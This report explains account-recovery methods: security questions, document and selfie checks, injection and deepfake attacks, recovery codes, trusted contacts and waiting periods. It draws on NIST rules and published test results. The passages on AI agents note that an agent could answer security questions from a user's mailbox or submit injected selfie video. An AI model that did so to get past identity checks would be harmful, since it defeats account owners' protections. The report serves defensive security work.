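Microsoft's widely used login service, Entra ID, still lets organisations offer security questions for resetting a forgotten password, though not to administrators. Microsoft will withdraw the option in March 2027 because the answers are often easy to guess and the method is unreliable.

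Some schools object to losing knowledge questions because their pupils often have no phone, personal email address or identity document, which the usual replacements require. Vemula Srisai (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, called the concern valid but told one school that there would be no exception for education, and recommended moving away from fully self-service resets. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because a teacher's recognition of a child is far better evidence of identity than the name of a pet, which many classmates may know.

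These cases do not establish how many commercial websites still use the questions.

### Why detecting fakes does not help

An impostor with a stolen credit file can correctly name the account holder's lender. A detector of synthetic content cannot flag the answer because nothing in it is synthetic, and an impostor who types it into a web form does not need to speak.

Knowledge questions are weak because many other people know the answers or can find them. In 2008 an intruder got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president, by answering questions about her date of birth and where she had met her spouse. For less famous people, Bonneau, Just and Matthews cite studies in which friends, family and acquaintances guessed answers correctly. GAO warned that criminals could use data from the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit agency, to answer record-based questions.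 Customers cannot change facts such as their birthplace after a leak.

AI agents make it even harder to defend the assumption that only the account holder knows the answers. An agent with access to its user's email and files could find them in an airline's welcome message, a mortgage statement or a scanned birth certificate. The user, the agent and a thief who had broken into the mailbox would all give the same answer, so the service could not tell which of them had replied or whether the user had agreed to the request.

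Using obscure questions to prevent guessing would favour software over people, because it would mostly turn away owners who rely on memory. Only 9% of owners in Google's data could give their frequent flyer number, but a program with access to the right mailbox could find it in seconds.

For sites that still ask security questions, NIST suggested in 2022 that users let a password manager generate random answers. Attackers can't guess or look up these answers, and a leak at one site no longer exposes the answers at others. But the answer then becomes a second password stored in the same place as the first, so a user who loses the password manager loses both, and an agent or thief with access to it can use both. A recovery code on paper is a better backup because it is stored separately.

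### What the questions are worth as one signal

Bonneau and colleagues concluded that security questions had some use in combination with other signals but should never stand alone. Google used them only when a text message or backup email address did not work, and never treated a correct answer as sufficient proof of ownership.

How much knowledge questions help depends on who is trying to get in. As an invented example, suppose that the device, location and timing of a recovery request leave a 10% chance that it comes from an impostor. The service then asks for the city of birth and gets the right answer. If the impostors are strangers with ten guesses each, the chance falls to about 1%, based on Google's figures for that question. If they have data as good as the IRS thieves had, it is still at least 8%.

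A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because owners forget so often. A service with users like Google's in the US would turn away four in ten genuine owners if it refused everyone who answered wrongly, while a well-prepared thief might pass. It makes more sense to respond to a wrong answer with a further check. Similarly, under NIST's rules for fraud checks, a service must give people who fail one a way to resolve the problem, and should offer those who fail in an automated process a trained person to review their case.

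NIST also requires services to keep unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct. Otherwise, a thief could use the check to find out which entries in an unreliable stolen file were right.

Security questions are inexpensive and need no phone, and with a limit on attempts they hinder an impostor who is guessing at thousands of accounts. But a service that uses them usually has to store the answers in readable form, and a leak would help impostors at every other site where its users gave the same answers.

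## Identity documents and video selfies

A service may ask a locked-out user to photograph an identity document and record a video selfie instead of answering knowledge questions, because a document and a live face are harder to share than answers. NIST lists this recovery method as repeated identity proofing. It works only for accounts whose owners the service has already identified.

The user normally does the check alone, on whatever phone is available. The service receives only images, and its software must use them to determine whether the document is real, whether the person is real and whether the document belongs to that person.

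### The steps of a remote check

The user first photographs the document. NIST requires the service to capture this image live and to check that a physical document is present, to stop people from uploading altered copies. Document validation software then checks the photo for security features and signs of tampering. If the document has a barcode or machine-readable strip, the software must also compare its data with the printed text.

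The user then takes a selfie or a short video, often in an app that takes the picture automatically once the face is centred and large enough. Software crops the portrait out of the document photo, compares it with the selfie and produces a similarity score. A score above a preset cut-off counts as a match.

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Passive checks analyse images the user has already taken, while active checks require an action, such as blinking or turning the head. The service then combines the results and lets the user in, refuses, or hands the case to a member of staff.

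The most important check depends on what the impostor has. An impostor with the owner's real passport will pass document validation but must still pass the face match and the liveness check. An impostor with a forged licence showing their own photo can pass both of those, so only document validation can stop them.

### What the error rates count

Each step can let a fake through or turn a genuine user away. Testers measure the two errors separately at each step, and NIST sets maximum rates for most of these errors.

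| Rate | Formula | NIST limit |
|---|---|---|
| False match | Pairs of different people the software accepts ÷ all pairs of different people | 1 in 10,000 |
| False non-match | Pairs of images of one person the software rejects ÷ all pairs of images of one person | 1 in 100 |
| Attack acceptance | Presentation attacks the system accepts ÷ all presentation attacks | Below 7% |
| Genuine users rejected | Genuine users the liveness check treats as attacks ÷ all genuine users checked | None |
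| Forged documents accepted | Forgeries the software accepts ÷ all forgeries it processes | 10% |
| Genuine documents rejected | Genuine documents the software rejects ÷ all genuine documents it processes | 10% |

NIST's 7% applies to attacks that get past the whole face check, including both liveness detection and face matching. Tests of liveness software alone use the same formula but count every attack the software fails to flag.

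Raising the cut-off for a face match reduces false matches but rejects more account owners whose licence photo is ten years old. The false match rate measures how often the check matches one person's face to another person's document. It doesn't cover impostors who show the camera a good copy of the owner's face. A better copy scores higher, so the check also needs a liveness step.

### The Homeland Security tests

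In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested commercial products for document validation, face matching and liveness separately. The department set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure. It released the results between January and March 2026 without naming the vendors.

Face matching went best. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, the test used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that ten of the 16 systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals. Taking the selfie caused few problems, but some systems failed when cropping the portrait out of the document, and three rejected more than half of the genuine pairs.

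Paravision's system had the lowest false match rate, confusing two different people 26 times in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about once in 300,000. Impostors who resembled the owner demographically raised the median system's false match rate about elevenfold. Only seven systems kept the rate acceptable against them, and only Paravision's kept it below 0.01%. Shufti, another vendor that met every goal, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of this kind, which is 0.02%, or twice NIST's general limit. This harder test is more relevant to account recovery, because a brother or cousin may look like the owner and know where the passport is.

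Document validation had the worst results. Of seven systems tested on documents from Maryland and California and forgeries from a Homeland Security laboratory, five accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* concluded that none was robust, which is slightly too strong because one system met every threshold.

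That system appears to be Microblink's. It accepted 0.88% of forgeries and rejected 3.15% of genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Incode's system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.79% of forgeries. A pass from Microblink's system therefore multiplies the odds that a document is genuine by about 110 (0.9685 ÷ 0.0088), and a pass from Incode's by about 7 (0.994 ÷ 0.1379). One unnamed system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so a pass from it made a document more likely to be forged.

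Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems. Eight of the passive systems rejected few enough genuine users to meet the threshold, but only one stopped enough attacks. Three active systems stopped enough attacks, and two rejected few enough genuine users. The three vendors below have identified themselves.

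| Vendor | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy | Active | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |
| Idemia | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |

These are among the best of the 18. According to Paravision (2026), the next-best passive system accepted eight times as many attacks as Paravision's, which would be nearly 14%. A bank can't look up its supplier's result unless the supplier discloses it, and vendors that did badly have little reason to do so. NIST does require services that follow its guidelines to publish the test results of their face matching systems.

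### From single steps to the whole check

An owner has to pass every step, so the rejections add up. A service that combined Microblink's document validation, a face matcher at NIST's limit of 1% and Idemia's liveness check would refuse about 8.7% of owners if the errors were independent (1 − 0.9685 × 0.99 × 0.952). With Paravision's liveness check, the figure would be about 4.6%. The errors probably overlap somewhat, because a dark room spoils both the document photo and the selfie.

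Tests of complete products have found worse results. The US General Services Administration recruited people across the country to try five commercial products on their own phones and in their own surroundings. The 3,991 who finished photographed their identity document and took a selfie for each product. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that the products wrongly refused 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them.

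Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they could not move to a brighter room and try again, as a real user might. This makes the rates look worse than they would be in practice. But the analysis also left out people who gave up partway, as some real users would, which makes the rates look better.

An earlier round of Homeland Security tests supports the same conclusion. Only 5% of the more than 3,000 combinations of systems tested verified at least 90% of legitimate users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

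### Why a liveness result says little about injection

A presentation attack puts something false in front of the camera, such as a photo, a screen or a mask. NIST describes an injection attack as inserting forged or modified media between the point of capture and the software or person making the comparison.

Liveness checks built for presentation attacks look for traces of the false object, such as the surface of a screen or the edge of a mask. An injected video has no such traces because nobody held anything up to a camera. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, notes that the best liveness systems now easily detect a screen, but that this does not help when there is no screen. Carta directs a testing laboratory and edited the European specification on injection attacks.

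A system could therefore stop every mask in a test and still accept most injected videos. Liveness checks may stop some injected videos, since a forged video also has to look alive, and NIST acknowledges that these checks give some protection. But test results against masks and screens don't show how much protection they give against injected videos.

The rally's published figures do not fill this gap. Its liveness track used only presentation attacks, in three classes that Paravision describes as printouts and screen replays, masks and cut-out photos, and costlier methods with specialised hardware. Incode lists "injection attack resistance" among the goals it met in the document track, but the measures reported for that track were forgeries accepted, genuine documents rejected and system errors, none of which counts injection attacks separately.

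Allgrove, of the testing laboratory Ingenium, called the detection of presentation attacks "fairly mature at this point" in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, which presents injection as the industry's main fear for 2026. His assessment seems generous given the rally's results, at least for the average product. Carta cites a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024, from the vendor iProov, and a 200% rise in 2023, from the analysts Gartner. Without a starting count, these growth rates don't show how common the attacks are.

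### The controls and how laboratories test them

NIST's 2025 guidelines require services to guard against injection in every remote check by looking for signs that the images did not come from a genuine camera, analysing all submitted media for forgery, and protecting the connection that carries the media. Services must also test their forgery detection against available fakes and document how many it misses. NIST recommends, but does not require, authenticating the camera or device itself.

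If staff run the check by video call, the service must train them to notice signs of manipulation. They must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the user to move an object in front of their face. NIST considers video calls vulnerable to injection too, even with a member of staff on the call.

NIST sets a 7% limit for presentation attacks but no numerical limit for injection attacks. It also acknowledges that liveness checks and live document capture cannot handle every case.

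CEN/TS 18099, which the European standards body CEN published in November 2024, gives laboratories a way to test defences against injection attacks. A laboratory looks for an attack that gets through, tries to reproduce it, and then rates it. The specification's three levels, basic, substantial and high, differ in the number of attacks and the days of testing. It covers defences that detect a false source, such as a camera that doesn't exist, or false content, such as a swapped face.

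A pass therefore means that a competent laboratory failed to get in within the time allowed. It doesn't show what percentage of attacks would succeed. Carta warns in the presentation that no system is invulnerable. European rules have begun to require the test. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated European standard for identity proofing in trust services, such as electronic signatures, requires independent testing under CEN/TS 18099. An online shop's recovery page would normally fall outside that standard.

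### Extra signals

Researchers have tried several ways to catch attacks that ordinary liveness checks miss. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, trained software on more than 30,000 browser sessions to judge whether the video came from a real camera. When they set it to accept 10% of attacks, it rejected 14.6% of genuine users. Lowering the share of accepted attacks to 1% raised the share of genuine users rejected to 68.3%, and lowering it to 0.1% raised that share to 91.7%. They recommend a lenient setting, with other checks to catch the attacks it accepts.

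The service can also ask the user to make random gestures. A pre-recorded video can't respond to an unexpected request, and software that swaps faces in real time may make visible mistakes when the head turns. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) recorded 108 sessions with six volunteers, 36 genuine and 72 with a swapped face injected into the video. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then made a random series of gestures.

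Firc and colleagues used AUC to measure how well a detector separated attacks from genuine sessions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 over the gestures. But changes of expression made no clear difference, and one type of gesture worked worse than holding still against one of the two face-swapping tools. They conclude that services should keep retesting their gestures as the attack tools change.

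The complete system, which also required users to finish each gesture within a time limit, accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). Two more or two fewer rejections would have made the rejection rate 17% or 6%, so it is a very rough estimate. All six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group and sat in daylight in front of the same equipment.

Rantahalvari and colleagues examined how a phone moves during a selfie. People holding a phone tilt it upright, keep it fairly steady for the picture and then lower it, while a phone on a stand hardly moves. The researchers collected 375 selfie captures from 30 people and compared them with a few dozen simulated attacks. Their best method for stopping attacks still accepted 32% of the simulated ones, while rejecting 2.4% of genuine captures. It caught every case in which the phone lay on a table or mount, but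 missed most of those in which a real person's movements were slightly mistimed.

That study included no real injection, and an attacker holding a real phone would produce real movement. All participants also sat down and used the same phone model. The signal is worth having because it requires no effort from the user, but Rantahalvari and colleagues present it only as supporting evidence.

Combining such signals, like asking two knowledge questions instead of one, shuts out more owners because they have to pass both. Suppose a service required users to pass both the camera test at its lenient setting and the gesture check, and the two tests' errors were independent. It would accept only about 0.3% of injected videos (0.10 × 0.028) but refuse about 24% of owners (1 − 0.854 × 0.889). This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different people and equipment.

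### A hundred impostors among 10,000 requests

As with voice detectors, the effect of a check's two error rates on a service depends on the share of requests that are fraudulent. In this invented example, a service receives 10,000 recovery requests, 100 from impostors and 9,900 from owners, and can run its check at a lenient or a strict setting.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks accepted | 5% | 1% |
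| Genuine users rejected | 3% | 10% |
| Impostors who get in | 5 | 1 |
| Owners refused | 297 | 990 |

The lenient setting reduces the share of impostors from 1% of the people checked to about 0.05% of those admitted (5 of 9,608). But about three in four of the people it refuses are owners (297 of 392), and at the strict setting about nine in ten are (990 of 1,089). Staff who assume that anyone who fails the check is an impostor would usually be wrong.

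The strict setting stops four more impostors but refuses 693 more owners, or about 173 for each impostor stopped. If each wrong refusal costs the service £15 in staff time, the strict setting saves money only when a takeover costs more than about £2,600. Takeovers might cost that much for a few of an email provider's customers and many of a bank's. This calculation excludes the harm to refused owners, some of whom may never get back into their accounts.

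Allowing retries also lets more impostors through. An impostor with a 5% chance of passing one attempt has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. Retries help an owner who was refused because they blinked or stood in a shadow, but they help much less if the cause is the owner's phone or face, which is the same each time. A service therefore can't fix wrong refusals by allowing unlimited attempts.

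### Who is refused most

Lighting and equipment account for many refusals. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems with 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted a system as good enough if it rejected fewer than 3% on each of three phone models.

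Seven of the nine systems managed this when staff guided the volunteers under office lighting, four when the volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and one in dim light. One system rejected 66% of genuine users on one phone in dim light, but almost none on the same phone in the other two conditions. The study's statistical model predicts that a system rejecting 1.4% of genuine users in the office would reject 2.8% with the automatic app and 5.4% in dim light.

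Someone recovering an account is usually alone, perhaps using an unfamiliar phone late at night, and a video selfie check is more likely to refuse them in these conditions. Howard and colleagues warn that businesses may respond to such refusals by loosening their settings, which weakens the check against attacks even in good light.

One product that Fatima and colleagues tested refused 15.8% of participants overall, but more than 21.3% of Black participants and of people with the darkest skin tones. That gap is too large to be explained by chance, and it means the product refused these groups at least a third more often than average. NIST's rule for face recognition allows no group to do more than 25% worse than the whole population. The rule does not apply to a complete check, which also includes document validation, but the product would have broken it if it did. The product with the lowest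 refusal rate, 10.5%, showed no significant difference between groups, so a service does not have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

Some of the rally's active liveness systems had higher error rates for older users, according to Paravision, which sells a passive system. People without an identity document can't begin the check, and a thief who takes a bag may get both the owner's phone and driving licence.

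NIST recommends that services provide trusted referees for these cases, meaning trained staff who can look at additional evidence and decide based on a person's circumstances. A service may also accept an applicant reference, someone who vouches for the user and has passed identity proofing at the same level or higher. These routes cost more per case, but the invented service above would need them for only a few hundred people. The routes also need protection, because an impostor who can't get past the software will ask for a human, as the callers to Clorox's help desk did.

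### Comparing the user with a face on file

A service that kept a face image from the original identity proofing can compare the new selfie with that image instead of a newly photographed document. This catches an impostor who uses a forged licence with their own photo, because their face will not match the owner's face on file.

NIST's highest level of identity proofing, which takes place in person, requires services to collect and keep a biometric sample, partly to support account recovery. At the lower levels, keeping one is optional, and a service with no face image on file has to verify the user from an identity document again. NIST also requires services to get the user's explicit consent to collect and use biometrics, record that consent, and publish a retention period and deletion process. A service therefore should not use a customer's profile photo, or a selfie collected for another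 purpose, for a recovery check without asking.

Faces also change, and NIST lets services collect a new sample periodically. Updating the sample needs at least as much protection as recovery, since an impostor who can replace it will pass every later comparison. If an impostor opened the account in the victim's name and enrolled their own face, the stored sample would keep the victim out.

A stored face sample does not protect against injection, because an injected video can show the owner's face whether the service compares it with a passport or with the sample. Storing samples also creates a collection of faces that a thief might steal, and the owners cannot change their faces.

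### Why the check shuts out agents

A liveness check is meant to confirm that a living person is present at that moment. An AI agent cannot be that person, whatever authority its user has given it. NIST's guidelines define a "person" as a natural person and explicitly exclude "non-person entities".

An agent could have a scan of its user's passport, a folder of selfies and the user's full permission. If it sent the selfies or a video generated from them, it would be carrying out an injection attack. An impostor could send the same kind of images, so the service could not make an exception for honest agents without also admitting impostors. The user's permission does not help until the service has confirmed that the user owns the account. Controls against these attacks look for simulated cameras and devices, so they would probably also stop an agent that works on a remote server.

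An agent that got through the check would therefore reveal a weakness in it. Stronger defences against injected video will make this less common. The agent can still help with the clerical work, but the user has to appear on camera.

Video selfies also exclude users who cannot hold a phone or follow instructions, such as someone who has had a stroke. NIST's guidelines allow another person, called an applicant reference, to vouch for such a user's identity or condition. The service may ask for evidence of the relationship, such as a notarised power of attorney.

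## Recovery codes, trusted contacts and waiting periods

A user can still recover an account with a code if a face check fails or the service never recorded their identity. Checking a code doesn't depend on how the person entering it looks or sounds, so synthetic media can't imitate a code. An impostor has to guess the code, steal it or persuade somebody to hand it over.

### How the codes work

NIST sets different rules for saved and issued codes. A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, which takes 20 digits, or 11 characters if the code mixes letters, digits and symbols. The service hashes the code, scrambling it as it does passwords, which works because the user copies the code exactly. A thief who stole the hashed codes and could test a trillion guesses a second would need more than three months, on average, to find one. Each saved code works once, and the service must then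 give the user a new one.

Issued codes need only six digits, but they expire after at most 10 minutes if sent by text message or phone call, 24 hours by email, 21 days by letter within the contiguous United States and 30 days by letter elsewhere. When a user adds an address for these codes, the service must first send a confirmation code there and have the user return it, unless it already checked the address during identity proofing. Returning the code shows that the user could receive messages at that address on that day, which may be years before the recovery.

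If the code goes to a recovery contact, the service may allow an extra 24 hours for the contact to pass it on. The service must let users see and change their contacts, and should remind them once a year to review the list.

### The odds of a lucky guess

An impostor's chance of guessing a code is the number of guesses allowed divided by the number of possible codes. NIST requires services to disable a code after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row.

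| Code | Possible codes | Chance within 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Six digits | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 64 random bits | about 18 quintillion | about 1 in 184 quadrillion |

The 1 in 10,000 chance applies to one account, so an impostor who tried 10,000 accounts could expect to get into one of them. NIST chose a cap of 100 wrong attempts as a compromise, because a lower cap stops more guesses but also forces more people into account recovery. Services may set a lower cap and may also slow guessing down. With a 30-second wait after each wrong attempt, an impostor can make only about 20 guesses in the ten minutes before a texted code expires, and the chance falls to 1 in 50,000. The count of wrong attempts also has to carry over when the service sends a new code. If it reset each time, ten codes would give an impostor about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

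### What each kind of account needs

NIST sorts logins into three assurance levels. Level 1 requires one factor, such as a password. Levels 2 and 3 require two, and at Level 3 one of them must be a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device. The recovery rules depend on the highest level at which the user can log in.

| Login level | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | One code: saved, issued or passed on by a recovery contact |
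| 2 | Two codes of different kinds, or one code plus an authenticator the user still has, or repeated identity proofing if the service has identified the user before |
| 3 | The same as level 2 if the service identified the user at one of the two lower levels of identity proofing. After proofing at the highest level, a match with the biometric sample taken in person |

Codes sent by text message and by email are both issued codes, so one of each does not satisfy the level 2 rule. This is sensible because someone who steals an unlocked phone can often read both. A user who has lost the phone but remembers the password needs only one code, because the password counts as the remaining authenticator.

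The level 3 rule is hard to reconcile with the principle, stated by Saxe, that recovery must be at least as secure as login. A level 3 login resists phishing because the key does not produce a usable response for a false site. But unless the service identified the user at the highest level, a user can recover the account with a saved code and a texted one, and an impostor can trick the user into typing either into a false page. NIST does require the service to send a letter whenever someone recovers a level 3 account.

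### How codes get lost or stolen

A texted code goes to whoever controls the phone number at that moment. An owner who loses a phone can receive codes again once the phone company moves the number to a new SIM card. In a SIM swap, an impostor uses the same procedure to take over the number, and the ten-minute limit doesn't help because the impostor receives the code immediately. Saxe also lists phishing of email accounts and weaknesses in SS7, the signalling system that phone networks use to route calls and texts, and notes that the service sending the code cannot fix any of these. The service can at least check that the code is entered on the same device and browser that requested it.

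Owners also fail with issued codes. Roughly a fifth to a quarter did in the Google data, though those attempts are more than a decade old.

A saved recovery code cannot be rerouted, but its owner can lose it. Saxe describes users who never copy their codes, store them carelessly, or keep them in the same password manager as the login the codes are meant to replace. It is less clear how often each happens. *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed users of an encrypted email service because little was known about how people manage their codes.

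Services do little to check that users keep their backup codes. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) opened accounts at 71 websites and turned on multi-factor authentication (MFA) at each. Of the 39 sites that issued backup codes, only six tried to make sure the user had kept them. *Adventures in Recovery Land* reports that 28 of 78 services tested the same way never mentioned during setup that a user might lose the second factor.

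Apple offers an optional 28-character recovery key, which the owner saves. Recovery then requires both the key and a code sent to the owner's trusted phone number, so a SIM swap alone does not open the account. Setting up the key turns off Apple's standard recovery process, so an owner who loses both the key and access to the account is locked out permanently. Apple advises keeping copies in more than one place, but not in its own password, photo or notes apps, which a locked-out owner could not open.

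A spare authenticator can remove the need for account recovery. NIST requires services to let users register several authenticators and recommends that services encourage them to register at least two. *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication* (Kunke, Wiefling and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 ways of recovering an account that has no password. The researchers judged one-time codes vulnerable to phishing. A second security key avoids that weakness, but the user has to register it with each service and, after losing a key, remove the lost one from each service.

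Providers such as Apple and Google copy synced passkeys to each of a user's devices. A user who loses every device has to get back into the provider account first, and can then use the synced passkeys to sign in to other accounts. Apple's and Google's recovery processes therefore also protect users' accounts with other companies.

### Recovery contacts at Apple and Google

Apple lets a user name up to five recovery contacts, each of whom needs an Apple device. The contact reads out a six-digit code, in person or by phone, and the user enters it and sets a new password. Apple's *Account recovery contact security* explains how this also restores end-to-end encrypted data, which Apple cannot read:

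1. When the user adds a contact, the user's device creates a key that protects the data and encrypts that key with a second, random one.
2. The contact's device stores the encrypted key, and Apple stores the random key that unlocks it. Neither piece is any use alone.
3. At recovery, the contact's device generates the six-digit code. Once the user has typed it in, the two devices open an encrypted connection that Apple cannot read.
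4. The contact's device sends over its piece, along with a secret that Apple accepts as permission to release the other piece and reset the password.

Google began rolling out recovery contacts in October 2025, according to Android Authority's *Recovering your Google account after a hack* (2025). Google's *Recovery Contacts* describes them as a way to help people who have lost their phone or never updated their recovery number. A user can name up to ten contacts.

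Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* describes the reverse process, in which the locked-out user sees a number and gives it to the contact. The contact confirms the request by picking that number from three shown on their device. The number expires after 15 minutes, whereas NIST would allow a code texted to a contact to last up to 24 hours and 10 minutes. A short limit leaves less time for misuse, but it also gives the contact less time to decide.

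Both designs depend on account owners remembering whom they chose. Apple does not know who a user's contacts are, and warns users to remember them. In a 2009 laboratory study by Schechter and colleagues, cited by Amft and colleagues, 17 of 19 people recovered an account through trusted individuals, but some participants forgot whom they had named. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from two thirds to nearly 100%.

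### Contacts who are fooled or dishonest

A recovery contact knows the owner's voice, as does a manager asked to approve a reset, so a good voice clone can be convincing. A caller who claims to have lost their phone also has a plausible reason for using an unfamiliar number. If the contact calls the usual number and gets no answer, that doesn't show that the caller is an impostor, because an honest owner who had lost their phone couldn't answer either.

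Apple's *Get a recovery code for a friend or family member* tells contacts to give the code only to the friend directly and to refuse anyone else. This rule stops a stranger with a convincing story and, as worded, also a user's agent that calls on the user's behalf. It is less effective against a good voice clone, which sounds like the friend. Meeting in person is safest. On the latest version of iOS, a nearby contact can help by holding one iPhone over the other, with no code to read out. A distant contact can ask about something they did together, which no credit file records, though a thief who has read the owner's messages might know it.

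*SoK* points out that an Apple recovery contact could pose as the user after learning a few basic facts, such as the account's email address. Apple guards against this by checking whether the account is in active use and, if it is, also requiring a recent device passcode or an older iCloud security code. An owner who has lost every device may have no activity to trigger this requirement, and then depends more on the contact's honesty. Saxe suggests instead that the contact should only be able to start the recovery, with the service sending the code straight to the owner.

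A service can also require several contacts to agree. *SoK* traces this idea to a 2009 proposal and gives the example of BitKey, a device for storing cryptocurrency, whose owners can name three contacts and need two of them to recover. In an invented example, an impostor has a 10% chance of fooling any one contact, and an owner has an 80% chance of reaching any one in time. If the contacts behave independently, the results are:

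| Contacts who must help | Impostor succeeds | Owner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The only one named | 10% | 80% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 90% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 94% |

If any one contact can approve a recovery, naming more contacts makes it easier for both the owner and an impostor to get in. Requiring three of five contacts lets the owner in more often and the impostor less often than requiring two of three, but the owner has to find five people to trust. The independence assumption favors these schemes. If a clone that convinces one friend would convince them all, the impostor succeeds 10% of the time in every row. The table also leaves out other checks, such as Apple's passcode rule.

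### Telling the owner

NIST requires services to notify the account owner whenever someone recovers the account, adds an authenticator or replaces a saved code. Services must support at least two notification addresses per account and send the notice to all of them except postal addresses. The notice must explain what to do if the recipient did not make the request.

A letter is required for a level 3 recovery, for an account with no address other than a postal one, and for an account whose only other notification address received the recovery code. The last requirement exists because an impostor who can read a code in an inbox can also delete the warning that arrives there. An owner's AI agent may also read that inbox, so a message sent there is not an independent channel.

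Saxe also wants services to report failed recoveries, and to notify the old email address or phone number whenever somebody changes it. Otherwise an intruder could change the address first and receive the later warnings. Even with prompt notice, the owner learns of a successful recovery only after it has gone through.

### Time to object

A waiting period lets the owner stop a recovery before it takes effect. The service announces the request, holds it for hours or days, and completes it only if nobody objects. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits but sets no minimum.

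Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* describes a security hold of a few hours to several days, which Google applies when a request looks unusual. The hold may be longer for accounts with two-step verification. Google notifies the owner through the recovery details on file, and the owner can deny the request. Google may also apply a hold after someone uses a recovery contact if it wants more verification, so the owner can still stop the request if the contact was deceived.

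An Apple user with no trusted device and too few other proofs of identity can request account recovery, which Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in* says could take several days or more. Activity on any device already signed in to the account cancels the request. An impostor's request against someone who uses an iPhone every day should therefore fail even if the owner never reads a message about it. Because the same rule applies to the owner's own request, Apple tells people who start recovery on the web to turn off all their Apple devices and wait. A child playing on a forgotten iPad would cancel a genuine request, and so, presumably, would a thief using a stolen phone.

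A waiting period protects an account only if somebody objects before it ends. Suppose an owner has a 70% chance each day of seeing the notice and responding. An impostor's request would survive one day 30% of the time, three days 2.7% and seven days 0.02%. But some owners have abandoned the notification address or are in hospital. If 5% of owners never respond, 7.6% of impostors' requests survive three days and 5.0% survive seven. The four extra days therefore add little protection, and they make every honest owner wait longer. Keeping notification addresses up to date would help more than the extra days.

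Waiting periods do frustrate honest owners. In *How long is the wait period for Apple account password reset issue?* (Afghann, 2025), a parent on Apple's forum asks about a child's account whose recovery number belonged to an old phone. A reply quotes Apple's support article, which warns that contacting Apple Support cannot shorten the wait. This also means no impostor can talk a support worker into skipping the delay, whereas callers to Clorox's help desk talked workers into skipping their checks.

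Delays also protect recovery settings. A Google recovery contact can't help until seven days after accepting, and users can't add a contact during a lockout. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a feature that protects against a thief who has both the phone and its passcode. Away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone changing the account password, or adding or removing a recovery contact or key, has to pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass it again. The hour gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost, but the feature has to be on before the theft. According to Lister's *Gmail Hacked?*, if an intruder has already changed a Google account's recovery details, the owner has seven days to get the account back.

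### Checks that depend on the risk

Google's holds vary because Google scores each request for risk. Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) call this risk-based account recovery in *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* The service compares details such as the browser and network address with the account's history. It then lets a familiar-looking request through, adds steps to a doubtful one and may block a very suspicious one.

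Researchers tested Google's account recovery between October 2021 and March 2022 with four accounts of their own. When an account was protected by text messages, someone who could receive the texts but not the account's email could register a new email address from a familiar browser. Google sent a reset message to the new address after 48 hours and warned the owner in the meantime. The same person could not recover the account from an unfamiliar browser. Results sometimes changed from one day to the next even though the researchers had changed nothing, so Google was probably considering more than the browser and access to the texts.

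Büttner and colleagues then requested recovery at four other services, once from the usual browser and once from Tor, a browser that hides the user's location. LinkedIn added a step for the Tor request, and Amazon did so for one test account. Dropbox and the game shop GOG treated both requests alike.

These signals require no effort from the user, but they fail when the user loses the device they depend on. Someone whose laptop is stolen on holiday has to start recovery from an unfamiliar machine on an unfamiliar network. A request sent by an agent running in a data centre would probably look suspicious for the same reasons.

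### What services do when everything is gone

Most services have fewer recovery layers than Google or Apple. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered a second factor and found that the typical site offered one recovery route. About 38% directed users who had lost their second factor to contact support, 35% relied on backup codes, and a quarter gave no information about recovery.

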